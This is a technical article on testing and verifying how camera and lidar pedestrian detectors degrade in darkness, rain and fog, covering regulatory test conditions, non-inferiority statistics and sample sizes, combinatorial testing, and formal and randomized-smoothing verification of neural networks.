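Suppose q is 0.5 and p is 0.9. If the score reaches 0.5 in 92% of cases at 30 metres and in 85% at 35 metres, the distance lies between 30 and 35 metres. Estimating the probability requires an estimate of how much the score fluctuates, which changes with distance. The researchers therefore use a statistical test to find the distances at which the spread of the scores changes. Averaging over many values of q and p gives the average distance, which does not depend on a single threshold.

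These are the average distances in metres for the pedestrian dummy, with five detectors that their developers had trained on general images.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
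| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

Rain shortened the distance at which four of the five detectors found a pedestrian by day, and street lamps shortened it on rainy nights for all five. For the red car, street lamps increased the distance for four of the five detectors, from 21.5 to 37.1 metres for DyHead. Lighting a crossing because lamps help detectors find cars might therefore make pedestrians harder to detect.

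The researchers also tested five networks that outline objects pixel by pixel. Street lamps did not shorten the distance at which these networks detected the pedestrian, because on the rainy night that distance was already zero for all five without lamps. With lamps, it was between 0.6 and 5 metres. All the results come from one dummy at one site, with between 230 and 352 pedestrian images per condition, many of them from the same approach. The harm from the lamps may depend on where the dummy stood relative to them. However, this finding and the CX-5 result come from different places, methods and sets of detectors, so it is less likely that both are flukes.

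The comparison includes no tests on dry nights, so it shows the effect of darkness only in rain and cannot show whether darkness and rain reinforce each other. It also treats rain as one condition, so it does not show how performance changes between 20 and 40 millimetres per hour.

The distance has an advantage over average precision because an engineer can compare it with a stopping distance. The two measures can also change in opposite directions. In daytime rain, Grounding DINO's average precision for the pedestrian rose from 0.071 to 0.103, while its average distance fell from 22.4 to 12.6 metres. Average precision depends on which distances the images cover, and the pedestrian was on average 153 metres away in the rainy daytime images, compared with 108 metres in the clear ones.

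For a braking system, the engineer should use the distance for one fixed q and p instead of the average over many, since the car has only one threshold. The score also has to stay above the threshold at all shorter distances, which the detectors' confidence did not do in NIST's simulated scene with a tree.

### What the official tests cover

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets braking tests for cars and light trucks. NHTSA adopted it in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers, and the carmakers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025. The standard as adopted requires cars to avoid contact with a pedestrian dummy in a set of scenarios at speeds up to 65 km/h. It uses the same three light conditions as Hsu's tests: daylight, darkness with low beams and darkness with high beams. The tests include a child running out from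 behind parked cars only in daylight.

Daylight means at least 2,000 lux on the test surface, and darkness means at most 0.2 lux. These levels differ by a factor of 10,000, and the gap between them includes dusk, dawn and every street with lamps. It also includes the 10 and 20 lux at which the CX-5 behaved so differently. The testers do not run tests in rain, fog or smoke, or when a low sun is in line with the car.

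Carmakers design for Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, although the law doesn't require it. According to BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, Euro NCAP has assessed braking for pedestrians since 2016, using scenarios derived from accident data. Accident data is a sensible basis for choosing common cases, but this approach can miss a rare combination such as a road worker in full reflective gear at night.

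Euro NCAP also tests at night. It greatly widened the range of situations in 2026, but Auto.cz notes that the dummy's clothes do not vary. Euro NCAP announced that it would take the systems' performance in bad weather into account from 2026, but would rely on manufacturers' data instead of running its own tests. Interia reports that this was one reason for the ADAC's tests in the hall, which checked whether such data can be trusted.

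A pass in these tests shows that the car stopped for this dummy, at these speeds and in this light. Concluding that it also stops at 15 lux assumes that it never performs worse between two test points than at the worse of the two. The CX-5 at 20 lux, the CLA in light fog and the five detectors under street lamps all give reason to doubt that assumption. Extra test points should go where the doubt is greatest, which is where the way the car detects the pedestrian changes, for instance where street lamps take over from headlights or where the headlights switch from high to low beam.

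A carmaker can also tune its software to fixed test points, deliberately or not. If the tester instead picks the light level, the rain and the dummy's clothes at random from a published range for each run, the carmaker has to prepare for the whole range.

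## How many tests does it take to show that sensitivity is low?

Too few encounters in each test condition can make a sensitive detector look insensitive. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian 100 times by day and 100 times at night, and the detector misses the pedestrian 5 times by day and 10 times at night. The usual significance test gives a p-value of 0.18, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 18% of the time even if darkness had no effect. By convention, only p-values below 0.05 count as significant, so the test report might state that there was "no significant difference" between day and night.

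The 95% interval for the rise in miss rate is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates by day and at night and n is the number of encounters in each condition. It runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points. The results fit a detector that does slightly better in the dark, but they also fit one that misses 12 more pedestrians in every hundred.

Medical researchers have for decades mistaken a nonsignificant result for evidence of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although its own sample size calculation called for 1,800. The trial's report called the treatments equally effective, but the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also cites 24 trials of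 clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five had a significant result, but in the combined data from all 24, the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Similarly, a carmaker could run many small night tests, find no significant drop in performance in most of them, and still have a detector that is much worse at night.

### Comparing the interval with a margin

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the difference is small. Drug regulators accept it when a new drug need not be better than an existing one, only not much worse. For a detector, the tester must refute the hypothesis that the miss rate rises by the sensitivity margin Δ or more. The tester takes Δ from the safety analysis before the test, calculates the confidence interval for the rise, and accepts that sensitivity is low only if the whole interval lies below Δ. An equivalence test also requires the interval to lie above −Δ. Only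 the upper limit matters for safety, but the lower one helps detect implausible gains like those in the snowy JAAD videos.

The EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European drug regulator, uses a 95% interval, which limits the chance of a false acceptance to 2.5%. A 90% interval allows 5%, as *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* confirms by simulation. These invented results use the 90% interval and a margin of 2 points:

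| Encounters per condition | Misses by day | Misses at night | 90% interval for the rise | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 10% | −1 to 11 points | No | Not shown |
| 100 | 5% | 5% | −5 to 5 points | No | Not shown |
| 3,000 | 5% | 5% | −0.9 to 0.9 points | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 5% | 6% | 0.6 to 1.4 points | Yes | Yes |

The detector in the last row is certainly worse at night, but the difference is within the limit allowed by the safety analysis. Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a drug can likewise be measurably inferior and still meet the standard.

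Unlike an ordinary significance test, a non-inferiority test becomes easier to pass when the work is careless. Wrong labels, for example, shrink the measured difference, and FDA warns that such errors can produce a false finding of non-inferiority. Drug trials can guard against this by giving a third group a placebo. If the trial finds no difference between the established drug and the placebo, it could not have detected a bad new drug either. A detector test could similarly include an older detector that is known to do badly in the dark. If that detector also passes, the night recordings are too easy to show that the new one works well in the dark.

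EMA also rejects two shortcuts that would be just as tempting when testing perception models. If a trial was too small to exclude a relevant difference, the sponsor may not choose a wider margin that the trial can meet. In most cases, the sponsor also may not treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives engineers similar advice, recommending that they declare the margin before running the experiment.

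### The number of encounters

The sample size for a non-inferiority test is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (Δ − d)²,

where n is the number of independent encounters in each condition and d is the true rise in the miss rate. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted chance of passing a bad detector, and is 1.645 for 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the desired chance of passing a good one, called the power, and is 0.84 for 80%. If the detector misses 5% in both conditions and the margin is 2 points, then

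n = 2.49² × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.02² ≈ 1,470.

With 100 encounters in each condition, the same detector would pass about 16% of the time, even though darkness does not affect it.

The margin matters most because the formula squares it. Halving it from 2 points to 1 raises the required number of encounters to about 5,900. A true rise of 1 point in the miss rate has almost the same effect, since it uses up half of the 2-point margin, and raises the number to about 6,400. A detector whose miss rate really rises by 2 points should fail however many encounters are used. Lowering the chance of a false acceptance from 5% to 2.5% raises the number only to about 1,860.

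A margin of 2 points is strict by medical standards. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among the 58 trials that used a difference in proportions. A margin of 8 points would require only about 90 encounters per condition here.

Clear daylight is usually the cheapest condition to record, so a tester can collect far more encounters by day than at night. The uncertainty in the daytime rate then becomes negligible, and about 730 night encounters are enough. A paired test on altered images also needs fewer people, but it measures only the effect of the alteration.

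The number of encounters needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. With 0.4% misses in daylight and the margins calculated earlier from a limit of 1%, the formula gives about 1,370 encounters per condition for a margin of 0.6 points and about 49,000 for the night margin of 0.1 points. Both figures are rough, because 1,370 encounters would contain only five or six misses. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China*, which gives the same formula, restricts it to rates that are not close to 0 or 100%. For rare failures, exact calculations are safer. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses them to bound both the failure rate per obstacle and the number of obstacles per kilometre, because a claim about kilometres driven depends on both.

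### Twenty frames of the same pedestrian

The formula assumes independent observations, but a tester often has 20 successive frames of one pedestrian. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same encounter. With ρ = 0, every frame counts in full. With ρ = 1, all frames of an encounter have the same outcome, and the 19 extra frames add nothing. With 20 frames and ρ = 0.5, D is 10.5, so the 1,470 detections become about 15,400 frames, or 770 encounters per condition. Someone who ignored the correlation would have stopped at 74 encounters.

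The correction also depends on how much the encounters vary in length. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, which deals with animals in herds, gives the version for unequal groups:

D = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × b − 1]ρ,

where b is now the average number of frames and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. If the encounters average 20 frames with a standard deviation of 10, D rises to 13 and the test needs about 950 encounters.

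The correlation has to come from a pilot recording, and a detector can have a moderate correlation even if it never finds some pedestrians. The detector described earlier never finds 2% of pedestrians and misses the rest at random in 8% of frames, yet its correlation is only about 0.19.

The correction gives a reliable miss rate per frame, which is often the wrong quantity. If the limit applies to the share of encounters in which the detector fails to find the person in time, each encounter has one outcome, and the test needs the full 1,470 encounters at a 5% failure rate. Encounters can also be correlated, since pedestrians on the same drive share the weather, the street and the camera. With ten encounters per drive and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.9 and the test needs about 2,800 encounters.

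### What a clean record shows

Track tests often end without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Two successes in two runs are compatible with up to 78%, and the ADAC's hall tests could not narrow that further in any one scenario. It takes 59 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. For small rates, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate. Raising the confidence to 99.99% only about triples that number, because the 3 becomes 9.2. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses this range of confidence levels to estimate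 test distances for driverless cars.

Testing with no failures in one condition can also support a claim of low sensitivity. If the failure rate at night is below 2%, it cannot be more than 2 points above the daytime rate, whatever that is, so 149 night encounters without a failure are enough for a 2-point margin. But a detector that fails in 1% of night encounters has only a 22% chance of passing this test. The plan can allow for failures if it does so in advance, but the test then needs more runs. For a 5% bound, it needs 59 runs if no failures are allowed, 93 if one is allowed and 124 if two are.

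Some methods need fewer runs because they assume more. The certification step in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) treats a passed test as evidence for a range of similar cases, and that range is smaller when the test is harder. The minimum number of tests depends on how wide these ranges are. The Mazda CX-5's uneven braking under street lighting is a reason not to assume they are very wide.

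The clean-run bound also assumes independent runs, and 59 passes with the same dummy on the same night are worth far fewer than 59. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study what happens when the assessor doubts the independence. Their starting point is a cautious form of Bayesian reasoning, in which the assessor states only a few prior beliefs and the method uses the least favourable distribution that fits them. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, and wants to know whether it is below a required bound b. After n independent clean runs, the confidence is at least

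θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If the target failure rate is 0.1%, the bound is 5% and 59 runs produce no failures, an assessor who was initially 50% confident that the true rate was at the target rather than the bound becomes 95% confident. An assessor who was initially 10% confident reaches only 68%.

In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, where runs may be correlated, a flawless record gives less confidence than one with a few failures. A likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters, whereas a flawless record gives no evidence about what happens after a first failure. They also find that if the assessor has too little confidence at the start, good results eventually lower it further, which makes testing futile. For a detector, it makes more sense to spread 59 runs over many places and nights than to do them all in one place and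 look for a formula that corrects for the correlation.

### A lidar detector and too few recordings

The lidar study by Patel and Jung shows how much independence matters with real data. They compared clear weather with rain, near objects with far ones, and one dataset with another. Each comparison could show that the limit on false detections was met, show that it was exceeded, or be inconclusive. In a documented search of the literature on lidar detectors, Patel and Jung found no other study that tests whether a threshold chosen in one condition still meets its limit in another.

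When every frame was counted as independent, 168 of their 240 results were decisive, but only 5 were when the unit was a whole recording. All 5 were at a 10% limit that the researchers had included for exploration, not as a safety target. Under the clean-run bound, a limit of 1% requires at least 299 recordings per condition to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, and more if any of them contains a false detection. Of the 150 validation scenes in nuScenes, only 9 to 12 rainy ones were available for each step, too few to establish a limit below about 26% even if none contained a false detection. The complete dataset has only around 190 scenes with rain.

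The researchers could have calculated this minimum before training anything, and they suggest using it to plan recordings. Because of the minimum, rare conditions also have to make up a larger share of the recordings than they do of normal driving. A fleet that drives as usual and meets dense fog once in 1,000 encounters would need about 300,000 encounters to collect 300 in fog.

The minimum applies only to showing that a limit is met. A few recordings full of errors can show that it is exceeded.

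### Ten conditions at once

A safety case usually covers more than day and night. If the claim is that the rise in miss rate stays within the margin in each of ten conditions, the tester can run a separate test with a 5% error in each, without correcting for the number of tests. The claim is false if the rise exceeds the margin in even one condition, and the detector passes the test in that condition at most 5% of the time. Since the detector has to pass all ten tests, the chance of accepting a false claim is also at most 5%.

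Each condition needs more encounters if the engineers may keep the conditions that pass and remove the others from the operational design domain. If the rise is exactly at the margin in all ten, at least one condition will pass by chance about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the tests are independent). Dividing the 5% error rate by ten, to 0.5% per condition, keeps the chance of any false pass below 5% but raises the number of encounters from 1,470 to about 2,770 per condition. Patel and Jung recommend dividing the error rate whenever an argument relies on several outcomes, which is stricter than necessary for a claim that sensitivity is low in all ten conditions.

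Testing more conditions makes a good detector more likely to fail at least one test. If each test has 80% power, a detector that should pass all ten does so with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs 98% power and about 3,200 encounters. Using the same daytime encounters in every test makes the tests partly dependent, which changes these figures somewhat. Even so, a tester who plans for 1,470 encounters per condition will probably see at least one failure and be tempted to repeat that test until the detector passes. Each repetition gives a bad detector another chance to pass, so the plan has to state beforehand how many are allowed.

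### Combinations

Five attributes, such as light, rain, fog, distance and occlusion, with four levels each give 1,024 combinations. At 1,470 encounters per combination, testing them all would take about 1.5 million encounters. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), which generates test images from text descriptions, also has too many combinations to test them all, so it tests only a selected subset.

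Combinatorial testing makes that selection systematically. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) explains that a covering array is a short list of tests in which, for any t attributes, every combination of their levels appears at least once. For pairs (t = 2), 16 tests are enough here, because they can be arranged so that each of the 160 pairs of levels occurs exactly once. Fewer cannot work, because any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels and each test covers only one of them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the predecessor of ISO 21448 suggested combinatorial testing and that researchers have used it on computer vision for cars.

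The 16 tests measure the effect of each attribute separately and efficiently. Each level of an attribute occurs in four tests, and every level of the other attributes occurs equally often in those four. With 368 encounters in each test, or about 5,900 in total, every level has the required 1,470, because each encounter counts towards all five attributes.

However, a tester using this design can't distinguish an effect of one attribute from a joint effect of two others. Suppose the detector works well in darkness and in rain but not in both together. It will do badly on the tests that combine the two, and because each of those tests also has some level of fog, distance and occlusion, the tester may wrongly attribute the poor results to one of those attributes.

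The 16 tests that cover all pairs contain only 160 of the 640 possible triples, so a weakness that needs darkness, rain and a half-hidden pedestrian at once has a three in four chance of going unnoticed. Covering every triple takes 64 tests. The 2019 paper on covering arrays reports that combinations of two to four inputs account for more than 90% of software failures, but this figure comes from ordinary programs, in which the same input usually gives the same result. A detector may fail in 10% of encounters with the same settings, so one successful run with a pair of levels covers the pair but doesn't rule out a failure rate of up to 95%.

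*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of all possible combinations of t attributes that the tests include. This is useful for showing how much has been tested, but a safety case that cites "100% pairwise coverage" also needs the number of encounters for each pair and the number of misses among them.

### Borrowing evidence from other conditions

Some combinations are so rare that no test will contain enough of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained YOLOv12 on BDD100K and counted how many people it found in each kind of weather and light:

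| Condition | People found | People missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 16,101 | 8,549 | 35% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 35% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 42% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 77% |

The overall figure is almost the same as the clear-day figure, so it doesn't reveal the problem in fog. The rise is 7 points in rain at night and 42 points in fog. If each person counts as independent evidence, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 12 points for rain at night and starts at about 25 for fog, even with only 22 people. Those 22 may come from a few images, which would make the true interval wider, but the weakness in fog is hard to dismiss.

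Herd and colleagues estimate the share of people found in each condition as

(r + aW) / (r + s + W),

where r and s are the numbers found and missed, a is the share expected before any data, and W is the weight of that expectation, here 2. In fog, changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate from 22% to 28%, while for clear days it hardly moves at all. The method keeps the conditions apart and combines them only at the end, weighted by how often each occurs. For trucks on foggy nights, the data contained one truck, which the detector missed, and the estimate was 33% found. The 33% comes entirely from the prior expectation, and the researchers rightly treat the case as a call for more tests.

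Other Bayesian methods let the conditions inform each other. In a simple version, the estimate for one condition is

w × (its own miss rate) + (1 − w) × (the average over all conditions), with w = τ² / (τ² + v),

where τ² is the variance of the true miss rates between conditions and v is the sampling variance of this condition's rate. A condition with little data has a large v, so its estimate moves towards the average. For medical trials with 10 to 30 subgroups, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence that such pooling is more accurate across the subgroups as a whole.

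For a safety claim, the rare condition matters more than accuracy across the whole set. Suppose the average miss rate is 5%, the true rates vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the detector misses 10 of 50 people in fog. Then w is 0.22, and pooling lowers the fog estimate from 20% to about 8%, with a 90% interval whose upper end is about 13%. If the true miss rate in fog is 20%, pooling has hidden most of the effect and produced a narrow interval that excludes 20%. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, found the same kind of error for very small groups that differed from the groups they borrowed from.

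Before seeing any data, testers have good reason to expect a detector to do worse in fog than in other conditions, but pooling assumes they don't. *Model-based metrics* (2021) adds that pooling makes the estimates for different groups correlated, which complicates measuring the gaps between them, and sensitivity is such a gap. Pooling can help a tester decide where to record next, but a claim that the detector works well in fog should be based on encounters in fog.

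### Whether the test resembles the road

All these numbers apply only to the population the encounters came from. If a tester records 1,470 night encounters on the well-lit streets of one city, the interval is valid only for those streets. If darkness adds nothing there but adds 4 points on country roads, recording ten times as many encounters in the city would narrow the interval without revealing the effect on country roads.

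*Suitability Filter* (2025) uses an equivalence test to check whether a classifier's accuracy on new data stays within a margin of its accuracy on the original test data. In its examples, one image classifier was right for 56% of the images from Europe and 34% of those from Africa, and its accuracy fell from 55% on images from 2016 to 49% on images from 2017.

The best protection is to draw the places, dates and times of the recordings at random from the whole operational design domain, so that the interval applies to all of it. Where this is impossible, the second-best solution is a stricter margin. EMA asks for one when the patients in a new drug trial differ from those in the trials that justified the margin, and FDA advises basing any such reduction on specific, measured differences instead of a routine discount. A carmaker that has tested in only two cities could similarly measure how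 much the effect of darkness differs between them and subtract an allowance for that from the margin. With two cities the allowance would be little better than a guess, so the number of places needs planning as carefully as the number of encounters.

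## Can low sensitivity be proved for a whole range of conditions?

A test covers only the strengths of an attribute that the tester tried, and a detector may fail somewhere in between. Formal verification is a way to prove mathematically that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a defined set. For lighting, the set might be one photograph and all its brighter and darker versions within some range. The property to prove is then:

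for every brightness shift s between −ε and ε, the detector reports the pedestrian in image x + s, with a confidence above the threshold and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box.

Here x + s means that s is added to every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and ε is the largest shift considered. A proof shows that the property holds for all these shifts, while a single counterexample refutes it.

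### Trying every version

For one simple attribute, a tester can try every possible version of an image. Cameras usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so shifting all the values in an image by the same amount, up to 64 steps either way, gives only 129 versions. Darkening by a constant factor gives more, up to about 32,600, because different pixel values round to a new number at different factors. A detector that processes 100 images per second can test them all in under six minutes, whatever the size of its network. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses this kind of counting for twelve image changes and finds that the work grows only polynomially with the size of the image.

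Checking every possible image individually is infeasible when many things vary independently. A realistic dark image, for example, also contains sensor noise, which differs from pixel to pixel. If each of the 8,112 colour values in a tiny 52 × 52 image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has almost 3,900 digits. Proving low sensitivity to such changes requires a calculation that covers whole ranges of values at once.

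### Interval bounds

Suppose a network has only two input pixels, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and reports a pedestrian if the score 2a − b is above 0.6. The score is 0.8. Now let the brightness shift by up to 0.1 either way.

The simplest method gives each pixel its own range, so a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the highest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. Since 0.5 is below the threshold, this proves nothing. But a score of 0.5 requires a to get darker while b gets brighter, which no uniform shift can do. If both pixels share the same shift s, the score is

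2(0.6 + s) − (0.4 + s) = 0.8 + s,

which lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The detection is now proved for the whole range. The wider bounds were correct but loose, and a property that a tool cannot prove may still be true. If noise can change each pixel separately, 0.5 is a score that can really occur.

In a real network, the ranges get looser from layer to layer, because each layer works with the ranges from the one before. Exact methods avoid this looseness but may have to search through every case (Gowal, 2019, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*). Plain intervals take so little computation that developers can use them during training, which makes the finished network easier to verify.

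Between these extremes are methods such as CROWN, which bound each number in the network between two straight-line functions of the input. The lines preserve the fact that all pixels share one shift. Most units output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the bounds are inexact when z can take either sign. If z can lie between −1 and 3, for example, the tightest straight-line upper bound allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting the range at zero removes this error because the unit's output is a straight line on each side. A search called branch and bound repeats such splits, on units or on the range of the shift, until it has proved the claim for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

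The search makes a large difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on the same problems. On a small detector, a deliberately simple tool that used line bounds without the search proved 8 of 72 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds the search and other refinements, proved 66.

### Turning fog and occlusion into network inputs

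To verify a detector against an attribute, researchers put extra layers in front of it that turn a few numbers into an altered image. The verification tool then treats those numbers as the inputs. Uniform fog needs only one number, the share of light that gets through. *DeepCert* (2021) verifies image classifiers, including one for traffic signs, against haze, blur and changes in contrast. These changes usually alter individual pixels too much to be covered by a proof against small, independent pixel changes.

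*OccRob* (2023) adds four layers that draw a patch over the image. A patch in one colour needs four inputs for its position and size. If the patch can have any pattern, each of its colour values is also an input, which adds 2,700 inputs for a patch of 30 × 30 pixels. A real van or hedge varies more than a single-colour patch but less than an arbitrary pattern, and a proof for a plain grey patch does not cover it.

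Some effects are too complicated for the proof tools. In *veriFIRE* (2026), which concerns a wildfire detector, the sensor manufacturer's exact formula for blur was available but could not be used in a proof. The paper instead trains a second network to imitate the formula and places it in front of the detector. It describes the imitation's error as negligible compared with the sensor's own noise, but strictly the proof applies to the imitation rather than to the exact formula.

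*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) applies occlusion proofs to a related task, locating chosen points on an object. With a loose limit on the error in the points' positions, its method proved 199 of 200 images safe against small occlusions, compared with 95 for an earlier method. With the tightest limit, testing found no failure in 86 of 97 images, but the proof succeeded for only 10. Nobody knows whether a harmful occlusion exists for the other 76.

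### Boxes, overlap and duplicates

A proof for a classifier only needs to show that the correct class keeps the highest score, which means comparing outputs. A detector also has to place a box, and the overlap with the true box is a ratio of areas that depends on all four of the predicted box's coordinates.

Suppose the true box is 10 units wide and 10 high, and a tool has proved that each side of the predicted box stays within 1 unit of the true side. If the two areas are bounded separately, the shared area is between 64 and 100, and the total covered area is between 64 and 180. These bounds guarantee an overlap of only 64 / 180 = 0.36, which fails the usual limit of 0.5. But the shared area is 64 only if the predicted box is 8 by 8 and lies inside the true one, and then the total is 100. The true worst case is therefore 0.64, so the detection is guaranteed to pass. As with the two pixels,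 the bound is loose because it combines extremes that cannot occur together.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) solves this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It shows that the overlap always grows as a side moves towards its true position, so the worst box has every side at one end of its range. With four sides, that leaves 16 boxes to check. For brightness shifts of up to 0.006, the exact calculation certified 86% of the images and the loose calculation 39%. With plain intervals inside the network, neither calculation certified any images.

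Duplicate removal is harder, because the software compares boxes and a small change can alter which ones it keeps. Published proofs mostly avoid the problem. The runway network outputs exactly one box and no confidence, so it cannot miss a runway through low confidence. The small detector in the competition, a cut-down YOLOv2, outputs 845 boxes, and the property to be proved is that at least one of them still finds the object. Duplicate removal can still discard that box if a badly placed box with higher confidence overlaps it.

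### The strongest results for detectors

| Source | Network and image size | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Runway finder, about 17 million weights, 256 × 256 | Brightness up to 0.004 | 94.4% of images proved |
| Cohen and colleagues | The same | Brightness up to 0.008 | 66.7% proved |
| Ladner and colleagues | Small YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | Limited noise in every pixel | 66 of 72 proved, 6 undecided |
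| Ladner and colleagues | Another small YOLO, about 100,000 weights | Two varying inputs | 11 of 39 proved, 28 refuted |

The competition allowed an average of five minutes per property in the third row and just under six in the fourth. The team behind α,β-CROWN also supplied the third row's problems, and the detector in that row had been trained against harmful noise, so the 92% success rate is probably higher than an ordinary detector would get.

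The runway result covers a very small range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.004 is one of the 255 steps in a stored image, too small to see. By comparison, the mildest darkening in the drone study described earlier removed two thirds of the light. The percentages also come from 36 images, all from one airport in clear weather. The guarantee was weakest when the runway was far away. In one distant image, the proved overlap fell to 0.34 at a shift of 0.002.

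To use such results in a sensitivity claim, a tester has to count every unproved image as a possible miss. The runway finder's miss rate on these images then rises by at most 5.6 percentage points for shifts of up to 0.004, and by at most 33.3 points for shifts of up to 0.008. The true increases may be far smaller, but these bounds are too loose to show that they stay within a margin of 0.6 points.

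In a larger system, a guarantee covers only the range proved for every part. Cohen and colleagues combined their result with a published proof for a second network that locates the runway's corners in the cropped image. The runway finder passed on every image up to a brightness shift of 0.002, but the corner network only up to 0.00005, so the pair is guaranteed at most up to 0.00005. Even that is optimistic, because the proof for the corner network assumed a fixed crop, while an overlap of 0.5 lets the crop move by a third of its width.

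Network size alone does not prevent a proof. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of those properties let only a few pixels change. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a modified YOLOv2 that other researchers trained with interval bounds and certified on runway images of 128 × 128 pixels. It concludes, however, that formal methods are not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. Newer work extends these methods to the standard designs SSD and YOLOv3, for images with a single object.

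### Certificates from random samples

Randomized smoothing can cover much larger changes, but because it relies on random sampling, there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. For brightness, the software makes many copies of the image, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs a classifier on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the image gets darker, the center of the distribution moves but its shape stays the same. Most of the copies still resemble ones that the software could have drawn before, so the most common answer cannot change abruptly.

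Let p₁ be a lower limit on the share of copies that give the most common answer, and p₂ an upper limit on the share for the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every shift smaller than

r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. *Position* (2025) gives this formula for random noise in the pixels, and *TSS* (2020) carries the idea over to changes such as brightness and contrast. With σ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.15 × 2.56 = 0.38, almost a hundred times the range in the first runway result.

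The two limits come from a finite sample, so each has a confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, an unlucky draw makes at most one certificate in 1,000 wrong on average. This probability covers only the random draw for one image and does not measure how often the classifier fails on the road.

The certificate also applies to the whole procedure, not to the original network. To have the guarantee, a car must run the network perhaps 1,000 times per image, or 30,000 times per second for a camera that takes 30 images per second. The argument also assumes that two successive shifts add up to a single shift, which is false once pixels reach black, because brightening the image does not restore the lost detail.

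*General Lipschitz* (2023) used up to 1,000 samples per image and certified correct answers for 62% of test images when contrast could vary by 40% and brightness by 0.4 at the same time. When those ranges were halved but the image could also shift by up to 15 pixels, the share was 6%. *GSmooth* (2022) found that most kinds of blur are harder to certify than brightness, because two successive blurs do not simply combine into another of the same kind. This matters for night driving, where long exposures blur the image.

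These results are for classifiers. *Detection as Regression* (2020) adapts the method to detectors by adding random noise to the pixels and taking the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. If the change to the image is half as large as the noise's standard deviation, each median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the values from the original image's noisy copies. The tester checks the 16 boxes formed by combining these limits for the four coordinates. With 2,000 copies per image, a smoothed YOLOv3 had an average precision of 32% and a guaranteed average precision of 4.2%. The guarantee covers small changes to the pixels and does not extend to a change from day to night.

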